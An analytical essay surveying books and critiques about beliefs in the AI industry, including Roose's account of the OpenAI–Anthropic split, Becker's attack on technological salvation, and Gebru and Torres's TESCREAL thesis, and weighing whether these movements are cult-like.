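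Roose's account of OpenAI shows how many assumptions two hostile factions shared. *The Atlantic* published an extract in September 2026, and several Chinese outlets retold it at length. According to 龙's summary for a financial news site, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, five people told Roose about a 2017 fundraising idea called the "Countries Plan". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's leaders, thought governments would eventually seize AGI, so the company might as well auction the rights to it among the great powers first. That December, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there, wrote to them that the plan would worsen an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

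The two sides disagreed bitterly about the ethics of selling AGI before anyone had built even GPT-2, but they evidently agreed that AGI was coming and that states would want it badly. One person who heard the pitch remembered it as a crazy start-up plan whose last step was for the government to pay. Events since then have made the two sides' shared assumption look much less crazy, though an outsider at the time might have called it a prophecy.

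### Jobs, status and belonging

Sun's reporting is strongest on belonging, because she follows where people choose to work. Young people in San Francisco talk about escaping the "permanent underclass", by which they mean everyone who owns no part of an AI company when human labour loses its value. Sun says most of them don't literally believe in it, but many told her that the fear had led them to look for a job at an AI company. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said about half of her cohort had decided to finish early for such jobs and had chosen their dissertation topics to suit. Independent writers and policy advocates were also leaving to join the companies.

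One friend's count of one cohort suggests that the pressure here differs from that in a stereotypical cult, though the evidence is thin and people have always taken well-paid jobs. Cults typically take their members' money, while AI companies were offering a few researchers packages of $100 million. Recruits fear being left outside, and they feel this before they have joined anything.

The scene has no single scale of status either. Galaxy Brain's *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* (2026), an *Atlantic* podcast episode with Sun, divides the industry into two main factions, the "doomers", who fear that AI will end in catastrophe, and the accelerationists, who want to build it faster. Sun told 80,000 Hours that "doomer" is now the lowest-status label a person can have among venture capitalists and start-up founders. Ambitious founders there practise what she calls vice signalling, and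 she cites the start-up Cluely, which told its customers to "cheat on everything". Inside the AI companies, fear of catastrophe is respectable, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton share it. A young researcher who lost status with one group could therefore gain it with the other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a community that controls its members' whole social world.

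Sun suspects that some executives say they care about safety because their best researchers care about it and would otherwise work elsewhere. If she is right, interviews with executives are poor evidence of what they believe, and Roose's book relies heavily on people at that level. The researchers Sun spoke to had less reason to pretend, because she had promised not to name them.

Qureshi suggested to Sun that many people in AI live together, read the same books, go to the same parties and use the same jargon. Sun agreed that this was a big part of the industry's trouble with the public. She said her acquaintances look forward to endless leisure on a state income and to living for ever, and don't realise that many Americans want neither. This kind of insularity is familiar, and probably affects bankers and professors too. Qureshi's employer is itself involved, as it advises people who are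 drawn to careers at the AI companies.

### Who can compel whom

The British publicity for *The AGI Chronicles* promised "messianic claims, cult-like dynamics" and belief that could strike newcomers as insane. The American description doesn't mention a cult, and instead offers accelerationists in hacker houses and doomers at safety summits. Religious language also appears in the coverage. NPR used it in the title of *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), though NPR is also a partner in Roose's podcast, *Machine Gods*. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, recommends the book to business readers beneath a picture of the Ten Commandments in binary code. These phrases come from people with something to sell or a headline to write, and they describe how fervently people believe without identifying anyone who was forced to do anything.

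Roose also reports in the extract that Amodei came to regard Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a two-faced manipulator, and kept a record of times he felt Altman had misled him. Amodei once asked for the list of customers approved to test GPT-3, and later discovered a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. Amodei also fought for a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company would stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. Altman told him that Microsoft, which was about to invest $1 billion, wouldn't accept the terms Amodei thought necessary to preserve that promise.

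Amodei's group eventually left. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another summary of the extract, reports that the seven had been planning a company in a secret chat group and called the negotiations "The Divorce". The two sides bargained over how many staff the group could take, how long each had to avoid poaching from the other, who could keep research documents and whether they could criticise one another in public. In December 2020 the group announced its departure at a company-wide video meeting. Jack Clark, one of the seven, had just typed that he loved everyone when their screens went black. OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, closed their email accounts and locked their laptops.

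The scene is brutal and resembles leaving a sect, though many companies cut off departing staff in much the same way, particularly staff who are about to become competitors. Dissent ended the seven's time at OpenAI, but they went on to found Anthropic, which now employs thousands of people, and became very rich. They were also senior people with rare skills, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a junior employee with a work visa and no investors. Roose relied on insiders from both companies, which have commercial reasons to make each other look bad.

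The other three say less about control. Silver's categories describe how people think and what risks they take, so they are little help in analysing what one member of the River might do to another. Lovely writes constantly about power, but he means the industry's power over workers and the public. Sun asked her researchers what they thought AI would do to the world, not what their employers or housemates could do to them. She does, however, see employment as a subtle constraint. She thinks nobody on an AI company's payroll can do credible journalism or policy advocacy about AI, and that outsiders are right to treat such work as marketing. When an independent writer takes a job at one of these companies, there is therefore one fewer person in a position to criticise it.

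## Adam Becker and the view that the beliefs are a faith of the tech elite

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, thinks the AGI that Roose and Lovely fear is a fantasy, like living forever or settling other planets. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that all three ideas are bad science, that they console very rich people who are afraid of dying, and that they let those people mistake their own interests for humanity's. Rationalists and effective altruists matter to his argument because he thinks they helped develop this vision of the future.

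Becker once believed part of it himself. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), he told an audience that as a child he assumed the future was in space, and didn't question this for a long time. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (2025), he told the editor Justin Hendrix that as a physicist he comes from the same culture as the engineers he criticises, who think everything important reduces to science and technology.

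### Refutation, reading and a visit to Oxford

The political scientist Dave Karpf writes in *Book Review: "More Everything Forever"* that Becker's chapters read a thinker closely, explain the thinker's ideas more clearly than the thinker did, and then critique the science behind them in detail. Becker does this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a "Singularity", the point at which self-improving machines transform human life. Kurzweil lists milestones in evolution and technology, finds that they come closer together over time, and concludes that progress is exponential.

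Becker replies, in a passage on Goodreads' *More Everything Forever Quotes*, that people know far more about the recent past than the distant past, so the milestones they list will cluster near the present even if change hasn't sped up. Kurzweil also picked mainly biological milestones that led to humans, as if evolution had been aiming at them. Becker is at his best here because readers can check his reasoning without trusting him.

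Becker also reported from Oxford, where he visited Trajan House, then home to the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute. He found a cross between an academic centre and a start-up, with a vegan cafeteria, snack bars and a gym. There he interviewed Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute who wears a medallion for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Becker also interviewed Toby Ord, but not William MacAskill. Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist, told him that the cryonics companies were making "puddles of pink mush". The medallion suggests that Sandberg sincerely hopes to escape death, though Hendricks's comment suggests that cryonics won't work. Neither the medallion nor the comment has much bearing on whether AI is dangerous, or on how people at Trajan House treated one another.

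### The case against the rationalists

Becker begins the book with Yudkowsky. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) quotes the opening, in which Yudkowsky looks forward to perfect health and immortality, and thinks it unambitious to imagine anything less than mansions with robot servants for everyone. Becker also quotes the hero of Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* story, who finds "world domination" an ugly phrase and prefers "world optimisation".

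Becker wants to refute a rationalist argument that runs roughly as follows. Intelligence is a general ability, and a machine could have more of it than any person. Such a machine could repeatedly redesign itself to be more intelligent, until it far surpassed humans. It could then do almost anything, including abolishing death or killing everyone. Making sure that it shares human values is therefore the most important problem in the world.

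Becker disputes each premise. He told Hendrix that he doesn't think general intelligence "is a thing", and that the concept has a long and racist history. His objection to runaway self-improvement is that all exponential trends end, a point he makes about Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He also denies that greater intelligence would solve the worst problems. He says inequality, global warming and the threat of nuclear war persist because people disagree and have conflicting interests.

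Becker illustrates this last point with Sam Altman, who suggested in 2023 that a superintelligence could deal with climate change if people asked it how to make clean energy cheaply, capture carbon and build a factory to do this on a planetary scale. Becker compares this to asking a genie for three wishes. He says that much of the technology already exists and that the hard part is persuading people to use it.

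This is a good reply to Altman but a poor one to Yudkowsky, because a machine doesn't need to settle political disputes to kill people. Becker almost concedes this when he tells Hendrix that a superintelligence could solve global warming only by taking over the world, "and we don't want that". Rationalists don't want it either, but they fear it would happen anyway.

His other objections are also weaker than they look. Even if the trend in AI progress must end somewhere, machines could far surpass human ability before it does. And if intelligence is a collection of separate skills, machines could still overtake people at one skill after another. Becker is right that the terms are vague, but a vague warning isn't evidence that AI is safe. AI has also advanced much faster since 2025 than his scepticism would lead a reader to expect.

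David Wood, who also defended people worried about AI in 2019, makes a similar complaint on dw2blog (2025). He gives "three cheers" to Becker's attack on the moral certainty of technology leaders. But he thinks Becker goes "wildly wrong" about AI that escapes its designers' understanding and control, because Becker refutes weak versions of the real concerns.

### The case against longtermism

Becker's chapter on effective altruism, "The Ethicist at the End of the Universe", focuses on longtermism. Longtermists estimate that if humanity spreads through space, there could be as many as 10^52 future people (a 1 followed by 52 zeros). By that estimate, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs saving a billion people now.

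Becker's main objection is that the probabilities have very little basis. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a donation raises the chance of that enormous future by one part in 10^40. Its expected value is 10^12 lives, a thousand times more than saving a billion people today. If the true figure is one part in 10^45, the expected value falls to 10 million lives, and saving the billion is a hundred times better. Nobody could tell those two probabilities apart, yet the choice between malaria nets and AI research depends on which is right.

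Becker borrows another objection from the philosopher David Thorstad. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at one in six over the next century. If the risk stayed that high every century, humanity could expect to last only about six centuries, far too short a time to produce 10^52 people. The longtermist calculation therefore works only if the risk falls almost to zero after the present dangerous period and stays there for an immensely long time. Some longtermists expect a friendly superintelligence to keep it there, which Becker calls the "promise of a benevolent godhead".

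These objections don't apply to the simpler case for AI safety. If AI has even a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone within a few decades, that is reason enough to worry, whatever happens in the next million years. Becker responds to this case too, drawing on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that surveys of AI risk don't define AGI and question unrepresentative groups. But his strongest mathematical arguments are about the far future, and someone who cares only about people alive today could accept them all and still fear AI.

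Space is the subject Becker knows best. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *More Everything Forever*, he argues that repairing the Earth will always be a better choice than settling Mars, because Mars is cold, has low gravity and lacks oxygen and water. He also argues more generally that growth cannot be endless. Energy use that rises by 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years. At that rate, he told Hendrix, people would be using all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years, the sun's whole output 1,000 years after that, and all the energy in the observable universe a few thousand years later. This refutes the view that growth will continue for ever, but a longtermist needs only a very large population and could accept that growth will stop.

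The chapter is weaker on climate change. Ord had said that even about 20 degrees of warming would leave substantial habitable areas, although it would be "very bad". Becker responds by citing Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on civilisational collapse, who says 10 degrees would bring a mass extinction in the long term. Ord and Kemp could both be right, because a mass extinction need not include human beings. Becker also says that Ord and MacAskill are out of step with mainstream science. A critic who checked Becker's notes for this claim found a philosopher's review of MacAskill's book and an article by Émile Torres, a fierce opponent of longtermism, neither of which is a survey of what climate scientists think.

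One reader on the fringes of effective altruism responded to the book chapter by chapter and found this chapter a familiar left-wing critique. In the reader's summary, Becker wants the movement to keep away from billionaires, stop speculating about the future and work on changing the political system. The reader thought this would limit inquiry to ideas that are comfortable for someone with Becker's politics. The reader also accused Becker of attacking a crude utilitarianism in which the end justifies any means, and argued that most utilitarians accept that people should almost always follow ordinary moral rules. Yudkowsky had given Chivers much the same advice about rules.

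But the reader also disliked arguments that rest on tiny probabilities of enormous pay-offs, and wasn't a longtermist or a utilitarian. So even someone who thinks the rest of Becker's critique is wrong can agree with his best argument. The reply also shows that people can defend effective altruism without accepting the doctrine he attacks.

### Why he calls it a faith

Even if all these beliefs are false, it doesn't follow that people hold them religiously, because whether a belief is true is separate from how people hold it. A bad sales forecast, for example, is false but not religious. Becker needs separate evidence that the beliefs are a faith, and most of what he offers concerns what they do for the people who hold them.

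Becker told Hendrix that technology leaders have "almost a religious faith about how the world works". He thinks this faith gives their lives meaning, absolves them morally, and promises that they will overcome every limit, including death. He traces it partly to Christian millenarian thought of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which he thinks reached Silicon Valley through bad readings of science fiction. In the book he links Kurzweil's hope of defeating death to the early loss of his father, an account Karpf finds kind and generous. Becker also suspects that a fear of death drives the effective altruists.

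Chivers's warning against psychoanalysing one's way to the truth applies here. Kurzweil's grief may explain why he wants to live for ever, but it isn't evidence about whether anybody will. Becker seems to be aware of this danger. When he suggested to Hendrix that billionaires chase more of everything because they never feel safe, he called his own remark "irresponsible psychoanalyzing".

A better test of faith is how believers respond to evidence against their beliefs. Farrell, a professor of international affairs who admires the book, notes that Yudkowsky began as an optimist about controlling AI and became steadily more pessimistic. A man with a fixed creed would not have changed his mind about whether humanity was likely to be saved. A determined critic could still answer that he kept the central belief, that a machine will have the power to save or destroy everyone. The rationalists Chivers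 met enjoyed hearing objections to their worldview, which also counts against Becker.

Farrell prefers historical comparisons, likening the prophets of AI to the alchemists who sought eternal life and gold with the support of the emperor Rudolf II. He also cites the sociologist Max Weber's argument that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, and so helped to create modern capitalism. Farrell suggests that hopes of immortality may similarly have driven people to build AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative and expensive. If so, calling the beliefs a faith does little to settle whether the machines will work, since Calvinists' businesses could succeed whether or not their theology was true.

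Farrell also calls the rationalists and longtermists a "monocultural community" that has captured the debate about AI. This claim is easier to support than the claim that their beliefs are a "faith", because it requires only that people who talk mostly to one another come to share assumptions. He thinks most of them are neither stupid nor unusually hypocritical. In his view, a founder whose next funding round depends on the vision has a strong motive not to understand criticism of it, while ordinary engineers and writers have a much weaker one.

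### Whom the beliefs serve

Becker argues that the interests of powerful people often conflict with those of humanity, and that people welcome a theory in which they don't. In his account, a technology billionaire who believes AI will bring salvation can also believe that the best thing he can do for the world is to build his company as fast and with as few restrictions as possible. Becker adds that anyone who sets the terms of debate about the future gains power in the present. He writes in the book that one of Altman's proposals would make Altman "functionally the king of the United States".

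Becker thinks these people are sincere, and told Hendrix that they are "true believers". His publisher is less careful when it claims, in the NetGalley description of *More Everything Forever*, that Silicon Valley's obsessions "are about oligarchic power, not preparing for the future". That makes power the purpose of the beliefs, while Becker's argument only needs it to be their effect. People can sincerely hold beliefs that make them rich, and they may be harder to stop than frauds.

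The argument fits Altman much better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants the AI companies to stop. Becker addressed this in "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", his 2025 review in *The Atlantic* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares warn that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Religion News Service compares Becker's point with that of the AI critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who write "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". On this view, warning of extinction advertises the product, because a machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful.

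This is partly right, since fear of AI did help to found and fund the companies. But a warning can be useful to a company and still be correct. Becker's view also fits the effective altruists poorly. The reader who answered him chapter by chapter thought it "cheap" of him to leave out how much of their own incomes MacAskill and Ord give away. Trump administration officials also attacked effective altruism in 2026, which would be unlikely if its beliefs only served power.

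Becker's grouping of his subjects adds to the difficulty. In *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, an interview with Cognitive Resonance, he treats uploading minds, settling space and building AGI as parts of a single vision of technological salvation. Karpf praises Becker's book as a painless introduction to what critics call the TESCREAL bundle. The grouping shows a hope these people share, but it puts Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the technology, in the same camp as the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up.

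In extracts on Book Marks, *The Atlantic*'s reviewer finds Silicon Valley's utopianism "quasi-spiritual" but asks whether Becker sometimes goes too far, since most technologists are not so "blithe or blinkered". The publisher's page quotes the words "much-needed reality check" from the same review but omits this doubt. Becker told Hendrix that these ideas are far less popular among technology workers than among chief executives. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but Sun found many researchers at the leading AI companies who expected AI to transform or even end human life.

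### From "ideology" to "cult"

In the book, Becker uses the phrase "ideology of technological salvation", and Farrell quotes his summary of it: align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will do the rest. An ideology can have millions of adherents who have never met, so the phrase implies nothing about how a group treats its members. Within days of the book's publication, Becker used the phrase "almost a religious faith" in the interview with Hendrix. Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* then dropped the "almost" and said that Becker calls the vision a religion.

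That autumn Becker discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on video with his friend Karpf. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf lists among the highlights his own joke that rationalism is to Silicon Valley as Scientology is to Hollywood. By Karpf's account, Becker didn't find it funny "because it's just plain true". Karpf was more cautious, writing that rationalism "isn't exactly a cult, but it's not not a cult". The comparison works if it means that an odd local movement has won rich and famous admirers. But Scientology is also notorious for accusations that it punishes members who leave, and neither remark is evidence that rationalists do.

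By April 2026 the word "cult" had appeared without a hedge. In *More, Everything, Forever With Adam Becker* (2026), an episode of technology critic Ed Zitron's podcast Better Offline, either Becker or Zitron refers to "AI cults like the rationalists". The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the words read as part of Becker's answer to Zitron. In September, publicity for another podcast episode with Becker used the phrase "religious cult", though publicity is weaker evidence of a guest's opinion than his own conversation.

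Becker made the April remark while he and Zitron were discussing Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Mythos was alarmingly good at finding flaws in software. Becker was willing to believe that it helped with some kinds of flaw, but he agreed with Zitron that the announcement was a "marketing gimmick", a judgement that looks hasty now that AI has uncovered so many flaws. To explain why the public had taken the claim seriously, he blamed the rationalists' story of a machine that writes its own code, becomes superintelligent and ends humanity. He was fairly clearly complaining that outsiders had come to believe this story, and he didn't discuss what happens to a rationalist who stops believing it.

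## Political critiques of the movement as an ideology of power

Becker argues mainly that the technologists' predictions are wrong, so his case would weaken if the machines worked as promised. Other critics ask where the movement's ideas came from, who funds them and who gains power from them, which are fair questions even if the predictions are right. Their evidence is mostly published texts, funding and political ties. The best known of these critics are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, "The TESCREAL Bundle", set out the theory behind the acronym.

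### Seven ideologies in one acronym

The letters roughly follow the order in which the ideologies appeared. Transhumanists want people to re-engineer themselves into "posthumans", who might live for centuries or navigate by echolocation like bats. Extropianism was a libertarian form of transhumanism and the first to organise, with its own institute from 1988. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to cause a sudden break in history. Cosmists hope that posthumans will spread through the universe and redesign it. The other letters stand for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

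Gebru and Torres start with the problem of testing AGI. A program that reads X-rays has a stated purpose, so engineers can check its answers against cases with known diagnoses. AGI is supposed to do anything, so nobody can say which tests would be enough, yet companies are racing to build it. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that Gebru and Torres looked for the reason by reading what leading figures in the race had written, gathering investigative reporting on projects and money, and studying histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the seven ideologies drive the race, although they accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold them.

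The point about testing is the soundest part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on the history. Companies test their models for particular dangers, but they can't test for dangers nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky, whom the paper treats as a leading figure in the bundle, also thinks that nobody knows how to build such a system safely.

Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as one because they share origins and members, combine promises of paradise with warnings of doom, and attract the same billionaires. They also find the same discriminatory attitudes throughout, above all a preoccupation with IQ. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a 2023 Truthdig article, Torres argues that atheists who missed the hopes religion had offered invented a substitute, with cryonics in place of resurrection and AGI in place of God. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies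 that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in doing so. As with Becker's comparison, the resemblance to religion doesn't show that anyone holds the beliefs dogmatically.

### The line from eugenics

According to Gebru and Torres, eugenics came in two waves. In the first, followers of the Victorian scientist Francis Galton tried to improve the human stock by encouraging childbearing among people they considered fit and preventing it among others. In the second, which began in the 1990s, proponents hoped to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technology. Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

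In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call transhumanists neo-Nazis, according to Globaia's digest of the paper. Torres found an email to the list in which Nick Bostrom, later a leading philosopher of AI risk, claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email, but Torres objects that he never withdrew the claim about intelligence.

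It is harder to show that the movement's present doctrines depend on such ideas. Galton also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, partly to study heredity, but doctors who use regression today aren't practising eugenics. A theory's origin matters when the theory still depends on the objectionable premise. The case for AI safety depends on the premise that machines could outdo people at most tasks, but not on any claim that one race or class is cleverer than another.

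The critics also make too much of Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks. He included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would outbreed more intelligent ones, and Torres quotes him on this at length. But Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising, and that natural evolution was too slow to matter before other developments made the issue irrelevant.

A scoring system tested by the Centre for Effective Altruism is better evidence, because it concerns how the movement judged its own members. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described the score in Vox as PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Someone with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 would earn them. People also lost points for working on global poverty or climate change, and gained them for working on AI safety. The scheme had no racial element,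 but it scored members on both IQ and agreement with longtermist priorities, so their standing could have come to depend on their beliefs. However, it was one organisation's trial, and members who didn't know about it can't have felt pressure from it.

### Do shared roots and money make one ideology?

Brennan accepts part of the thesis. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things from AI, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose disagreements would seem small to a medieval peasant next to their shared belief in voting and free speech.

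In an essay that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy. Habryka of LessWrong made the same point when he said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist".

Torres's definitions add to the confusion. The Truthdig article first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, but later as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. Under the looser definition, a rationalist who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities belongs to the same movement as a cosmist who used to be an Extropian, though the two have no ideology in common. Torres has since said that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals don't count.

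Torres answers the larger objection by calling the fight over AI a "family dispute". DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists' and accelerationists' visions of the future are "more or less identical". On this view, they disagree about how dangerous it is to get there, and while arguing about that they neglect biased algorithms and the environmental damage AI does. This is partly right, because someone who doesn't want AGI at all gets little from a debate between people who both want it eventually.

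But people who hope for the same distant utopia can still want opposite laws now. Calling someone a TESCREAList suggests that they take AGI seriously, but not whether they would subsidise it or ban it. Gebru and Torres have said that Donald Trump's second presidency supports TESCREAL ideals, largely because of his alliance with Elon Musk, but his officials attacked effective altruism in 2026.

The historical claim is also incomplete. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the account "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The ambition to build AGI is therefore at least two decades older than the Extropy Institute. Gebru and Torres have a better case that the seven ideologies they describe revived the ambition and brought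 it funding.

Shared funders show a shared ideology only if they choose recipients who agree with them and would stop funding those who changed their minds. Peter Thiel was an early backer of both MIRI and OpenAI, but anyone who inferred Yudkowsky's politics from Thiel's donations would have been badly wrong. In private lectures in 2025, Thiel said that a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

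The funding totals also reveal little about how much power AI safety researchers have. Gebru and Torres count tens of billions of dollars from billionaires linked to the bundle. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which is also critical of the movement, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. Even if Gebru and Torres's total is only $20 billion, this spending is less than 2 per cent of it.

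AlgorithmWatch is more persuasive about who sets the agenda. It argues that once people treat superintelligence as humanity's destiny, it becomes more urgent than democratic government, the environment or holding companies to account. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru goes further and says that AI executives advertise their products as all-powerful and lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture". The charge could well be true of a company that offers to write its own rules, though not of campaigners who want its research shut down. Gebru also considers the existential danger overblown, which is a separate claim.

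Academics still use the thesis, sometimes without its qualifications. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Blackness in AI safety, argues that the bundle's utopia leaves out Black and marginalised people, and that the threat of apocalypse drives the bundle's members to develop AGI first. The second claim matches what worried researchers at Anthropic told Sun about staying in the race, but it doesn't describe Yudkowsky.

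### A critic who used to belong

Torres was a transhumanist, a longtermist and an effective altruist for about ten years, and wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Torres therefore knows the movement's literature better than most outsiders do. But that history also gives critics a reason to discount what Torres says, because people who leave a cause often judge it more harshly than people who never joined. This is a better reason to doubt Torres's interpretations than to doubt the quotations, such as Bostrom's offensive email, which readers can check.

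Torres explained the break in *Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, an episode of a podcast hosted by the journalist Gil Durán. A major reason was meeting Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of race and technology, and reading her book, which led Torres to ask whom the utopia was for. Rationalists say people should change their minds in this way. Torres says that the Future of Life Institute ousted them and removed their articles from its website after they turned against it. Torres has also received death threats, which Brennan condemns but doesn't blame on the movement, since people receive threats online over far smaller matters. Dropping a hostile contributor isn't coercion, but the institute's response is some evidence that people can lose their place for dissenting.

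Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) is a history of how Western thinkers have imagined the end of humanity. It argues that Christianity made extinction nearly unthinkable, because God had promised salvation, and that the fear returned as faith declined. The book also takes an ethical position that explains much of Torres's disagreement with longtermists. They count the future people who would never live as part of the loss, but Torres thinks only the way extinction happens matters. In Torres's view, if everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered, the absence of later generations would not be a further tragedy. Torres doesn't want this to happen, but someone who holds this view will see no reason to sacrifice present lives for a better chance of an enormous future.

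Torres worries most that people who expect paradise may excuse anything that brings it closer. Torres cites Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person for 50 years would be better than putting barely noticeable dust specks in the eyes of a vast number of people, and Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that governments should be willing to bomb data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that philosophers of every school discuss repugnant hypothetical cases, and that nobody has the power to put specks in that many eyes. On the bombing proposal, Brennan argues that almost anything one nuclear power does to another carries some risk of war, and that Torres, who also supports a moratorium on AI research, hasn't explained how to enforce one without force.

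Brennan has the stronger argument about the bombing, since a treaty that nobody would enforce wouldn't stop anyone. The reply about hypothetical cases is less reassuring, because Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some conclusions that other philosophers only discuss, and that the danger comes from this.

### True believers at OpenAI

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is also about power, but Hao, a technology journalist, spent years interviewing the people involved, about 260 in all, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI staff. OpenAI had let her into its office for three days in 2019, disliked the profile she wrote, and declined to cooperate with the book. She compares the AI companies to colonial empires, which seized land and labour in the name of progress. She also reports from Kenya on the badly paid workers who sorted disturbing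 text for OpenAI.

Hao came to think that many people at OpenAI meant what they said about AGI, and has described interviewees whose voices shook as they talked about it. She divides the believers into "Doomers" and "Boomers", her word for the accelerationists. Both groups are sure that AGI is coming and tend to conclude that people like themselves should control it. Her reporting is better evidence of shared assumptions than a genealogy of ideologies, because it comes from people who worked side by side.

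Hao also reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy of a deceitful AI at a retreat for the company's leaders. The story is easy to cite as evidence of a cult, but the events of November 2023 are more informative about control. OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman. Hao attributes the decision largely to senior colleagues' complaints about his honesty and conduct, and less to any doctrine about AI. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but nearly all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

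### Two books about the tech right

Two political books of 2026 seem to say less about the rationalists than their titles suggest. In *The Nerd Reich*, Durán, a former spokesman for leading Democrats, writes about the billionaires who want to escape or replace democracy. The Kirkus review of the book singles out Thiel; the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who would replace the president with a monarch-like chief executive; and Balaji Srinivasan, who promotes private micro-nations called "network states". In *It's all AI and bots and space travel*, Durán told Benson that the core of the book is Thiel's prophecy that AI and cryptocurrency would restructure the country and reward investors who saw it coming. Neither the review nor the interview mentions rationalists or AI safety.

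Durán works mostly from published material, which is a reasonable way to learn what powerful men want, since they have said so in public for years. One reviewer quoted on Book Marks' page on *The Nerd Reich* finds little original reporting in the book but values its guide to Silicon Valley's fringe sources. Another praises Durán for not putting access ahead of accountability.

On his podcast Durán goes further, presenting TESCREAL as a "scary new cult religion" with billionaires as its messiahs. He says he won't try to explain rationalism because it seems so irrational to him, and leaves that to Torres. The publicity for a later episode, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), refers to the "cult-like behavior" of technology executives. Durán is describing the ambitions of very rich men, who have little in common with a junior researcher in a Berkeley group house.

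Yarvin is the most likely source of confusion between the two worlds. The Point's *Homo Algorithmicus* pairs him with Yudkowsky as former bloggers from the rationalist community and its offshoots whom chief executives and policymakers now listen to. Chivers's chapter on the neoreactionaries discusses Yarvin under his pen name, Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin wants to abolish democratic government, while Yudkowsky wants governments to agree to a treaty against superintelligence.

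Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor's *End Times Fascism* grew out of their 2025 *Guardian* essay, which was also mainly about the far right and its billionaires. In the essay, they argued that rich technologists and religious nationalists have both given up on a shared future and are preparing refuges for a chosen few while everyone else faces disaster. That description doesn't easily fit people who devote their careers to preventing a catastrophe. It better fits a remark by Sutskever, who, Hao reports, told colleagues that OpenAI would build a bunker before it released AGI.

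## The FTX books on belief and belonging in effective altruism

The collapse of FTX seemed to support Torres's warning about believers who think their goals justify any means, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was getting rich to give the money away. Michael Lewis, Zeke Faux and David Z. Morris each wrote a book about him, and they disagree about how much his beliefs explain what he did.

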